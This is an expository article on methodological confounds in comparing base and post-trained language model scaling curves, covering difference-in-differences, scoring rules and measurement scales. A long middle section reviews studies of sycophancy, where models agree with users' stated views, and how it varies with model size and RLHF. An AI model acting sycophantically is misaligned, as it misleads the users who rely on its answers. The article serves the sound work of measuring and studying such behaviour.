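# Confounds in Comparing the Scaling Curves of Base and Post-Trained Language Models

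## What a comparison of base and assistant scaling curves tries to measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Researchers have often used base models to measure how language models change with size, but most people use the assistants that companies make from them. To see whether a finding carries over to assistants, researchers plot the same quantity against model size for both kinds of model and compare the two curves.

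The comparison often goes wrong because of confounds. A confound here is anything other than post-training that differs between the two sets of measurements and affects the score. For example, base and assistant models may get different prompts or scoring rules, and the large models may differ from the small ones in more than size.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may write the answer, or it may write more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the desired responses. The mathematics hardly changes from pretraining. As *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains, SFT raises the probability of the response's tokens,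 given the prompt and the tokens before them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People judge the model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The training data for many current base models already includes instruction data, which has blurred the boundary between pre-training and post-training.

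### What scaling curves look like

A scaling curve plots a measured quantity against model size, training data or training compute. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The most regular of these curves is for loss, the model's error at predicting text, which falls along a power law as models grow.

Scores on particular tasks are much less orderly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend.

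When performance gets worse with scale, researchers call the trend inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find examples and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. One winning task asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to favor the familiar ending, "fonder", presumably because they had learned the proverb more firmly. Inverse scaling also occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families average 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers picked problems on which large models did worse. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark.

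Some curves that fall with scale rise again in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any contest model. Performance was U-shaped on six tasks, still showed inverse scaling on four and improved throughout on one. They suggest that the U shape comes from a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. On this account, when asked what a beagle is *not*, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one recognizes that a beagle is a dog and answers "dog", and a large enough one accounts for the negation. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, and on several of the U-shaped tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also found an "inverted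 U", where performance rises and then falls, on a task whose prompt contains a planted instruction that the model should ignore.

A trend line fitted to two or three model sizes can mislead readers about other sizes. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the safe minimum for fitting a trend at around five sizes, and many comparisons of base models and assistants use fewer.

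### The difference of differences

Suppose there are two sizes, small (S) and large (L), and a base model (B) and an assistant (A) at each. The quantity of interest is the amount by which the effect of post-training changes with size, known as the size-by-post-training interaction:

D = [A(L) − B(L)] − [A(S) − B(S)]

Rearranging the terms gives [A(L) − A(S)] − [B(L) − B(S)], which is the assistants' slope minus the base models' slope. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences and use it to estimate the effect of a policy from two groups at two dates.

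A faulty test can change the sign of D. Suppose that, from the small size to the large, true accuracy rises from 50% to 60% for the base models and from 60% to 75% for the assistants. Post-training then adds 10 points at the small size and 15 at the large, so D is 5. If the prompt lowers only the small base model's measured accuracy, by 10 points, post-training appears to add 20 points at the small size, and D comes out as −5.

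| Case | Base, small to large | Assistant, small to large | Base slope | Assistant slope | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50 to 60 | 60 to 75 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Prompt costs the small base model 10 points | 40 to 60 | 60 to 75 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Prompt costs both base models 10 points | 40 to 50 | 60 to 75 | 10 | 15 | +5 |

In the middle row, the base curve is steeper than the assistant curve. Post-training actually steepens the trend, but a reader would conclude the opposite. In the bottom row, the prompt lowers the base scores equally at both sizes, so the slope is correct. The base scores are still too low, so post-training seems to add 20 and 25 points instead of 10 and 15.

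More generally, let e be the error that the test adds to each score. The measured value is then D + [eA(L) − eB(L)] − [eA(S) − eB(S)], so it differs from D only when the gap between the assistant's error and the base model's error changes with size. An error that stays constant across sizes cancels, even if it affects only base models. An error that grows or shrinks with size distorts the slope of any curve it affects, and it cancels from D only if it affects base models and assistants equally.

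There is good reason to expect such errors, because prompts affect models of different sizes differently. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt and kept the same models, the scaling curves for all four tasks that still showed inverse scaling on PaLM became U-shaped or flat.

### Cancellation depends on the scale

The bottom row of the table holds only because the example measures accuracy in percentage points. Many researchers prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. In log-odds, going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while going from 80% to 90% is a step of 0.81, twice as large. Two curves that are parallel in accuracy can therefore have very different slopes in log-odds.

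Constant errors stop cancelling too. Take 10 points off both assistants in the example, so that they go from 50% to 65%. Their slope in accuracy is still 15 points, but in log-odds it drops from 0.69 to 0.62. (Taking 10 points off both base models happens to do no harm, because 40% and 60% lie equally far from 50%.)

The same problem arises in economics. Economists who estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in two groups assume "parallel trends", meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that this assumption holds under every increasing rescaling of the outcome only in quite restrictive conditions, such as when the policy is effectively randomly assigned. For an example from psychology, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*,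 describe a memory experiment in which a longer delay lowers recall by 0.30 after little study and by 0.16 after much study. This apparent interaction between study and delay can arise even if their effects on memory strength simply add up, if recall is a nonlinear function of that strength.

Some interactions survive any such rescaling. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives a rule from measurement theory that some increasing transformation makes the two lines on the graph parallel if they do not cross, but none does if they cross. Nor can any such transformation make two curves parallel if one rises and the other falls. Rescaling can remove the interaction in the invented example. It may be unable to remove one reported in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which counts a problem as solved if any of 20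 attempts succeeds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, instruction tuning helped small models slightly, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model beat its tuned version by 95.4% to 91.5%. No change of scale can undo that reversal, but a confound could still explain it, because the prompt included eight solved examples, a format that may suit base models.

When no single measurement scale is clearly right, reporting the result on two is a reasonable precaution. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) does this in one of the cleaner experiments of this type. Base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, continued 100 series of numbers from simulated epidemics that grow exponentially and then collapse. At the longest horizon, post-training made the forecast error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series at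 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion. The interaction between post-training and model size was statistically significant for both raw errors and their logarithms.

All four models received the same prompt, a bare list of numbers, because base models do not reliably follow the chat format. This format was unfamiliar to the assistants, and that handicap might have grown with size. A control experiment makes this less likely. On series with steady linear growth, post-training raised the typical error by 20% at the smaller size and not at all at the larger. The comparison still covers only one model family at two sizes, and Merrill and colleagues point out that it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of Meta's post-training.

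Scoring rules with a pass mark or a ceiling can bend a curve more than a change to log-odds does.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

To find out whether a base trend survives post-training, researchers need a sound scaling curve for the assistants and must check its direction. Studies have found every possible outcome. In one of the contest tasks of McKenzie and colleagues, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing error. Larger base models tended to do this worse, and the decline was steeper in a series trained with RLHF. Other work they review found that RLHF reversed a decline on questions that invite common misconceptions, and that it created a new trend in which larger models leaned more toward liberal answers to political questions. The typing-error result deserves some caution because developers had trained the RLHF models on input laid out as dialogue,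 while the contest used plain text. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the results.

D addresses whether post-training caused a change of trend. Answering that question requires much more. Each assistant must come from the base model it is compared with, the test must treat both fairly at every size, and the post-training must be the same throughout. One must also decide what counts as "the same". *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* lists several quantities that vary at once, including the size of the base model, the amount of training data, and whether one counts that data in examples or in tokens. In the invented example, the trend survives because both curves rise, but post-training also changes it.

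*Does the base trend predict the assistant's?* Answering this requires many tasks or many model families, to test whether a steeper base curve tends to go with a steeper assistant curve. The answer can differ from the causal one. If post-training added 5 points to the slope on every task, base slopes would still predict assistant slopes perfectly. If it raised some slopes and lowered others at random, the average D could be zero while the base curves predicted very little. Prediction matters most to a safety researcher who wants early warning from base models, while someone deciding whether to change the post-training needs the causal answer.

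For some traits even the base curve is in doubt, as with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Ability and disposition

Sycophancy also differs in kind from skill at mathematics, because it is a disposition rather than an ability. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use the terms propensity and capability, which they informally describe as what a system tends to do and what it can do.

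Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction between abilities and dispositions mathematically. For an ability, the chance of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The chance of success therefore always rises with ability. For a disposition, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is likely only when the disposition θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, so a model chooses wrongly if it is reckless enough to take the 1% chance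 or so cautious that it takes the $10.

If models became steadily more cautious with size, their accuracy on such questions would first rise and then fall, and a plot would show an inverted U even though their caution only increased. Accuracy also depends on ability. If a small model cannot compare the three bets, its answers are weak evidence of its attitude to risk, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues kept their questions easy.

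The idea of a "true" score is also better justified for abilities than for dispositions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it in a test). When a bad prompt lowers a base model's score by 10 points, its performance drops but its competence is unchanged, and a better prompt can recover the lost points. It is less clear what a better prompt would recover for a disposition, because a base model can continue text by a flatterer or by a pedant, and the prompt largely determines which.

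Sometimes wording meant for assistants makes little sense for a base model. The experiments in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) pressure assistants with a sentence that starts "I believe the answer is". The researchers had to reword it for the base model, because the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model comes from post-training. So for a disposition, B(S) and B(L) have definite values only once the researcher has specified whose voice the base model should continue.

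## The dispute over whether sycophancy grows with size in base models

In 2022, Anthropic researchers reported that larger language models agreed with the user more often, even before any RLHF. This is the best-known test of sycophancy in base models, and in it the model wrote the replies of an "Assistant" that the prompt did not describe. People still cite the result as evidence that sycophancy comes from pretraining. But a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size.

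### The Anthropic result

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at various points in RLHF training, including zero steps. Their questions cover politics, philosophy and natural language processing (NLP) research. In each one, an invented user gives a short biography and then asks for the model's opinion, with two lettered answers to choose from. For example, Alice, an NLP researcher from California, disagrees with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. Neither answer is correct, so a model that ignored the biography should side with the user about half the time.

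The prompt labels the user's text "Human" and the reply "Assistant", and begins the reply with "I believe the best answer is" (or, for politics, "I believe the better option is"). Perez and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers and calculated the share of questions on which the answer that agreed with the user was more probable.

That share rose steeply with size, while the number of RLHF steps made little difference. On the political questions, the largest base model sided with the user about 75% of the time. In the notation of the previous section, the base slope was large and D was small. Perez and colleagues called sycophancy in pretrained models "worrying yet perhaps expected", because internet text includes many conversations between people who share views, for instance on Reddit. They added that RLHF does not remove the tendency and may encourage models to keep it.

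Two objections came from nostalgebraist soon after publication. One was that the tendency belongs to the Assistant character and not to the model, which can write many other characters. The other concerned calibration. A base model should spread its probability to match what usually follows such a text, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this Assistant is a flatterer, so a strong lean toward agreement looks like an error in prediction. (Another participant in the discussion doubted this, and guessed that agreement might simply be the right prediction for that training text.)

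Ethan Perez, the paper's first author, replied that the bare prompt was deliberate. The test gives a model one basic prompt and measures what fraction of the assistants it simulates show the behavior. He agreed that the evidence was not conclusive, since the team had tested only one prompt and others might give different results.

### The re-test on OpenAI's models

In the same exchange, nostalgebraist reported a quick attempt to reproduce the trend on random samples of 200 to 400 NLP and political questions. The table gives the average probability of the agreeing answer on the NLP questions.

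| Model | Kind | Agreement | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Base, smaller | 48% | 45–51% |
| davinci | Base, large | 49% | 47–52% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base, large, newer | 57% | 55–60% |
| text-curie-001 | Post-trained, smaller | 46% | 42–50% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Post-trained, large | 53% | 51–55% |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained, large | 60% | 57–63% |
| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained, large | 95% | 93–96% |
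| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained, large | 93% | 90–95% |

The two older base models were at chance, although davinci, with 175 billion parameters, is more than three times the size of the largest model that Perez and colleagues tested. Strong sycophancy appeared only in two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first with a form of supervised fine-tuning and the second with reinforcement learning, so the use of reinforcement learning does not distinguish these two from the rest.

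These numbers also give a rough estimate of D. If text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001 were made from curie and davinci by the same method, as their names suggest, post-training lowered agreement by 2 points at the smaller size and raised it by 11 at the larger. D is then 13 points, too large to be sampling error alone. In that case, the size trend in OpenAI's models would come entirely from post-training, while Anthropic's models already showed the trend before RLHF, which hardly changed it. However, the estimate assumes that the method was the same, and a difference in the two models' fine-tuning data would be enough to invalidate it.

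In 2023 nostalgebraist repeated the analysis more carefully and published the code, partly because people kept citing the original finding. The new analysis included davinci-002 and babbage-002, base models that OpenAI had released a few days before. Agreement with the user was 53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for davinci-002, and it did not rise with size among the base models. A commenter who worked at OpenAI then reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4, on 1,000 questions. Chance alone would rarely move that figure more than about 3 points from 50%, so the model does lean toward the user, but far less than text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which agreed 90% of the time or more. The results from curie to GPT-4 could be read as a slow rise of about 9 points, but they span several generations of models whose training data changed along with their size.

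The 2023 run used the NLP questions, whereas the plot that made the Anthropic result famous used the political ones. This difference probably matters little, because Perez and colleagues found the same basic trend on both sets, and the quick check in 2022 included political questions without finding sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

### Explanations that failed

Perez suggested that the two teams had computed different statistics. His team counted the questions where the agreeing answer was more likely, while nostalgebraist averaged that answer's probability. A model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.55 on every question averages 55% but scores 100% on the count. Base models are especially prone to this gap because they are trained to spread probability over all plausible continuations. A small but consistent preference for the agreeing answer in OpenAI's models would have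 looked like extreme sycophancy under the original method.

The hypothesis was reasonable but wrong. When nostalgebraist added the count to the code and ran it, the results were very similar to the averages. If both statistics are near 50% for the OpenAI base models, the models must have favored the user's side on some questions and the opposite side on others, in nearly equal numbers, rather than leaning slightly toward the user on every question.

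A commenter then noticed that the re-test's prompts had left out the words "I believe the best answer is" between the Assistant's label and the final opening parenthesis. With the phrase restored, davinci went up from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 went down from 53.5% to 52.6%. Across the models that nostalgebraist ran again, the changes were small and had no consistent direction, even among models of the same size, so the missing phrase cannot account for a gap of more than 20 points.

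The most serious doubt was whether Anthropic's zero-step models were really base models, since there was some reason to suspect that they had been fine-tuned before RLHF. Perez and colleagues wrote that they trained their models as Bai and colleagues had done in an earlier Anthropic paper. That earlier method included context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave without a particular prompt as it would with it. The prompt contained fourteen conversations with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. If the zero-step models had gone through this, they would already have learned to play an obliging assistant, and their sycophancy would be much less surprising.

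But nostalgebraist had already asked Perez this, and Perez answered that the paper used no context distillation, "and none before RLHF". The paper also describes the zero-step models as pretrained language models. Outsiders cannot verify this because the models were internal to Anthropic, but there is no evidence against it.

The same doubt does apply to other studies that start measuring at the beginning of reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 and found that some forms increased. Sycophancy was also present at the start, which they attributed to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. Because the model they started with had already been fine-tuned, their results cannot settle how a base model behaves.

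### A second family with a rising curve

Google's results also make it harder to believe that the Anthropic models were simply odd. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the same three question sets, in the same prompt format, to PaLM base models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which here meant supervised fine-tuning, raised it at every size, by 26.0% for the smallest model. When the researchers removed the user biographies, the models no longer showed a marked preference for the answers those users would have liked, which shows that the models had been responding to the user.

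It is less certain whether they became more *willing* to agree. Wei, Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote that larger models may just be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. Suppose every model sides with the user when it can identify the matching answer and otherwise guesses between two options. A model that identifies it on 20% of questions will agree 60% of the time, and one that identifies it on 50% will agree 75% of the time. The curve rises although the disposition stays the same. This is the mixture of ability and disposition described in the previous section, and it could produce much of the trend in both the PaLM and the Anthropic models. It does not explain OpenAI's flat curve very well, because a base model as large as davinci should have been able to match Alice's stated opinion to an answer letter. However, a model that always chose "A" would also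 agree about 50% of the time if "A" is the agreeing answer on half the questions, so we cannot tell from a rate near 50% alone whether davinci understood the task.

The literature also reports the original finding inconsistently. Wei, Huang and colleagues write in one place that Perez and colleagues showed that RLHF increases sycophancy, and in another that RLHF does not reduce it and sometimes increases it. The second version is much closer to what Perez and colleagues wrote.

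### Pretraining data

The remaining possible explanation is the training text. The three companies trained on different collections, and a model trained on more friendly forum threads might well predict more agreement. Nobody in the exchange tested this, which would have required training models on both kinds of text. One participant guessed that a pretrained model would always agree with the other voices in some prompts and disagree in others, because people agree a lot on some websites and mostly argue on others.

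Results from newer base models show that size is a poor guide to sycophancy across model families. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the same three question sets on the base versions of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Agreement was 71.4%, 71.6% and 72.1%, respectively. SmolLM3 therefore scored far above davinci, which is almost sixty times larger. The comparison is loose, because Yang and colleagues had the models write out their answers, used another language model to judge which side each answer took, and discarded answers with no clear stance. The similar scores from 3 to 8 billion parameters also do not form a scaling curve, since each model belongs to a different family. Even so, such a large gap in favor of the smaller model is hard to reconcile with a general rule that sycophancy in base models grows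 with scale.

One likely reason is that recent training text contains many conversations with chatbots. If those chatbots were sycophantic, a new base model asked to continue an assistant's part will imitate them, even without RLHF. This cannot explain the original trend, because Google trained the PaLM models, and Anthropic the models in the 2022 paper, before ChatGPT came out.

Studies that follow models through training support the idea that data matters, though its effect differs between models. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a moral verdict into a conversation as the assistant's own answer, had the user contradict it, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this excess jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the point where instruction data entered mid-training,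 a late stage of pretraining on selected text. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, although the model's pretraining data also included instruction-style text. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was present from the first checkpoint they could measure. When the user stated an opinion in a single message, with no earlier answer to abandon, OLMo-3's tendency to follow it barely changed during the jump. This limits how far the jump bears on the dispute, because the questions of Perez and colleagues resemble the single-message case.

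Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that some of the disagreement comes from treating a model's shift toward a claim in the prompt as the same behavior as giving up an earlier answer after an objection. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted toward a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Giving up an earlier answer after a plain objection was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. They also point out that the share of changed answers depends on both the force of the user's claim and the firmness of the model's first answer. De Marez and colleagues (2026) separate the two and find that instruction tuning mostly affects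 firmness.

The distinction resolves several conflicts between later studies, but not this one. Both Perez et al. and nostalgebraist measured agreement with a view stated in the prompt, on questions from the same collection, but got opposite results. If anything, Yao et al.'s findings suggest that OpenAI's older base models are the exception, though models may behave differently on questions of fact and questions of opinion.

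A rising curve for base models is therefore well supported in two families, Anthropic's and PaLM, and contradicted in a third. It is not a general law of scale, and predicting an assistant's sycophancy from it requires knowing which family the assistant comes from. The re-test also shows that post-trained models can be strongly sycophantic even when their base relatives show almost no sycophancy. It is still unknown why davinci stayed near 50%. The obvious experiment is to train models of several sizes on each of two collections of text, one with a lot of agreeable conversation and one with little, and ask them all Alice's question.

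## Scoring by likelihood and scoring by generated answers

Perez and nostalgebraist used likelihood scoring, which judges a model by the probabilities it gives to fixed answers. Yang and colleagues used generation scoring, in which the model writes an answer and a person or program grades the text. Researchers tend to use likelihood scoring on base models and generation scoring on assistants. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, includes this split in its instructions, although every question works in either format. When researchers follow this split, the scoring rule changes along with the post-training, and D will be wrong if scores under the two rules change differently with model size.

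### One question under four rules

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss this multiple-choice question: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The only sensible option is the whirlpool bath. Suppose that one model produces these invented numbers:

| Option | Probability of letter | Log-probability of text | Log-probability per character | Perplexity of statement |
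|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coffee cup | 0.05 | −9.9 | −0.99 | 21.6 |
| B. Whirlpool bath | 0.12 | −6.9 | −0.49 | 20.1 |
| C. Cup | 0.03 | −5.5 | −1.83 | 19.3 |
| D. Puddle | 0.20 | −4.6 | −0.77 | 23.4 |

Under the letter rule, the prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the tester picks the letter that is most probable as the next token:

choice = the letter with the highest P(letter | question, options)

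Here that is D, the puddle. The four letters together have only 0.40 of the probability. The rest is on other openings, mostly "Sure", and the rule doesn't count them.

The option-text rule leaves the list of options out of the prompt and measures how probable each option's wording is as a continuation. Long wordings are at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. Testers therefore usually divide the log-probability by the length in tokens or characters:

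choice = the option with the highest ln P(option text | question) / length

The puddle would win without the division, but with it the whirlpool bath does.

For the statement rule, the tester turns each option into a full sentence, such as "A human who wants to submerge himself in water should use a cup", and picks the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N it is

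perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Suppose the twelve opening words are one token each and have a total log-probability of −36. Adding "cup", with a log-probability of −2.5, gives an average of −2.96 per token and a perplexity of 19.3. This perplexity is the lowest of the four, so the model's answer is now the cup.

Under the generation rule, the model writes a text t and a program s extracts an option from it. The answer is correct if s(t) is the right option. Suppose the model writes "Sure! A person could sit in a whirlpool bath, so the answer is B." A human reader would mark this as correct. A crude program that takes the first standalone capital letter would return "A", from "A person", and record the answer as a coffee cup, so the same model has now given all four answers.

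### Ninety-five models

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these rules across model sizes. It covers 95 open-weight models, from 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters, and 88,910 questions from 10 multiple-choice datasets. To score by likelihood, the researchers had another language model turn each question and its options into declarative statements, then ranked the statements by their perplexity under the tested model. To score by generated answers, they gave the tested model the question and its options, let it generate up to 15 tokens, and used a program to extract its choice. Two language models checked the statements for a sample of 900 items and judged that 99% kept the original meaning.

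Statement accuracy rose slowly with model size and leveled off well below the best prompted scores, following roughly the same curve in base and instruction-tuned models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply and linearly with the logarithm of model size. Small models often did worse when prompted than when ranking statements, while large ones did much better. Prompted accuracy overtook statement accuracy at a substantially smaller size in the tuned models than in the base models.

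The two prompted curves were about equally steep, though the tuned models scored higher. So under either scoring rule, post-training changed the slope little, and D was small. But a researcher who ranked statements with the base models and prompted the assistants would see a nearly flat curve beside a steep one, and might conclude that scale improves performance only after post-training.

The difference between the curves seems to depend on whether the model has the options in view and can choose among them, rather than on whether answers are scored by likelihood or generated. In a control experiment on 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues again scored options by likelihood, but this time as continuations of a prompt that contained the question and all the options. The near-flat curve disappeared, and scores rose with model size much as they did for prompted answers. The slopes did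 not differ significantly (p = 0.58), though that does not prove them equal.

Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly improves the link between a model's preferences and its choice of answer, and leaves those preferences largely unchanged. Another possible explanation is that statement ranking is too insensitive to detect the change. The statements for each item share most of their wording, and for most models the average perplexity gap between the first and second choices was close to zero. Small differences in wording could therefore decide many items and hide real gains in knowledge.

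The comparison has other limits. Some families have many more models than others, and some sizes come mostly from one family. The researchers did not know how much text many of the models had trained on, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of training data. The two kinds of model also got slightly different prompts in the main test, though not in the control. The base and tuned curves do not cover the same models. For instance, the 104-billion-parameter model comes from Cohere's Command-R family, which contributed three tuned models and no base models. Finally, the paper says it excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but its inventory includes one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose place on a size axis is debatable.

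### Letters or option text

Base models must learn to answer with letters, and small ones often have not. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, scored 15 base models by letter and by option text. These are some of their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing gives about 25%:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text |
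|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 to 6.7 | 24.1 to 26.6 | 31.4 to 44.6 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 13 | 52.6 to 67.3 | 54.2 to 56.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 to 70 | 79.3 to 93.7 | 57.1 to 69.0 |

The Pythia models appear to barely improve as they get larger when scored by answer letter, but they gain 13 points when scored by option text. The Llama 2 models gain 15 points by letter and only 2 by option text.

The Llama 2 row shows that changing the scoring rule can produce a large D by itself. If post-training left the models unchanged, but a researcher scored the base models by option text and the "assistants" by letter, the slopes would be 2.0 and 14.7 points. D would then be 12.7, although its true value is zero.

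Having every model answer with letters does not solve the problem. If post-training teaches a small model to answer this way, its score can rise sharply even though it has learned no science. A large base model that already has the skill doesn't get this boost, so post-training appears to help small models more and D comes out too low. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, similarly found that more demanding test methods lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Their tests covered analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar.

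A model's ability to use the letter format depends on its training as well as its size. Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, through training and found that it began to master the format after about 400 billion tokens. By the end of training, it scored 66.9% by letter on ARC-Challenge. An earlier OLMo model of the same size scored only 27.2% by letter, but 46.4% by option text.

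Gu and colleagues propose the OLMES standard for base models, which scores every model both ways and keeps the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard. It avoids underrating what small models know merely because they cannot use letters, but the scoring method can then change partway along a curve. In Llama 2, the smaller model's result would come from option text and the larger one's from letters, which gives a slope of 13.1 points, close to the letter slope. For a curve that will be compared with an assistant's, it seems better to publish both sets of scores.

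### Competition between wordings

Option-text scores can also mislead, because a language model divides its probability among all possible strings, including many that mean the same thing. Asked where to submerge oneself, it may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and very little to the correct option, "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when the right option is written "U.S. of A."

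Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability it has after a neutral lead-in:

score = P(option text | question) / P(option text | "the answer is:")

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the lead-in, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. "Whirlpool bath" is 1,000 times more likely after the question than after the lead-in, and "puddle" is only 100 times more likely, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher score.

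The correction can change the level of a scaling curve, its slope, or both. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose by 15 to 17 points under all three formulas (raw probabilities, length normalization and the correction). The corrected scores were about 25 points above the raw ones at both sizes, and a constant difference like this has little effect on the slope. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the gain was 23 points with raw probabilities, 36 with length normalization and 19 with the correction. A HellaSwag curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

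It is less clear that competition between wordings explains the benefit of the correction. To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. They measured how well "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" each predicted the same sentence about the bar closing, rather than comparing them as endings to "The bar closed because". The scoring rules then gave identical results, as they must when only one string is scored. If competition had been lowering raw-probability accuracy, removing it should have raised accuracy. But accuracy did not improve much in the GPT-3 models. It stayed at 68.4% in the smallest and fell from 85.2% to 83.6% in the largest.

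*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition cannot change which option scores highest. If the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options, adding all of it to the second option would still leave the first ahead. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, at most 0.15 is left for other strings, which is less than the gap of 0.35.

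### First tokens and written answers

The letter rule has a different problem with assistants, which may not begin their replies with a letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model went on to write. They tested six assistants on public-opinion questions and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On the opinion questions, the two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 assistant. Refusals caused a large part of the disagreement, because a model that declines to answer still gives some letter the highest probability.

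On MMLU, where refusals were less common, the disagreement shrank with size:

| Llama 2 assistant | Answers that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
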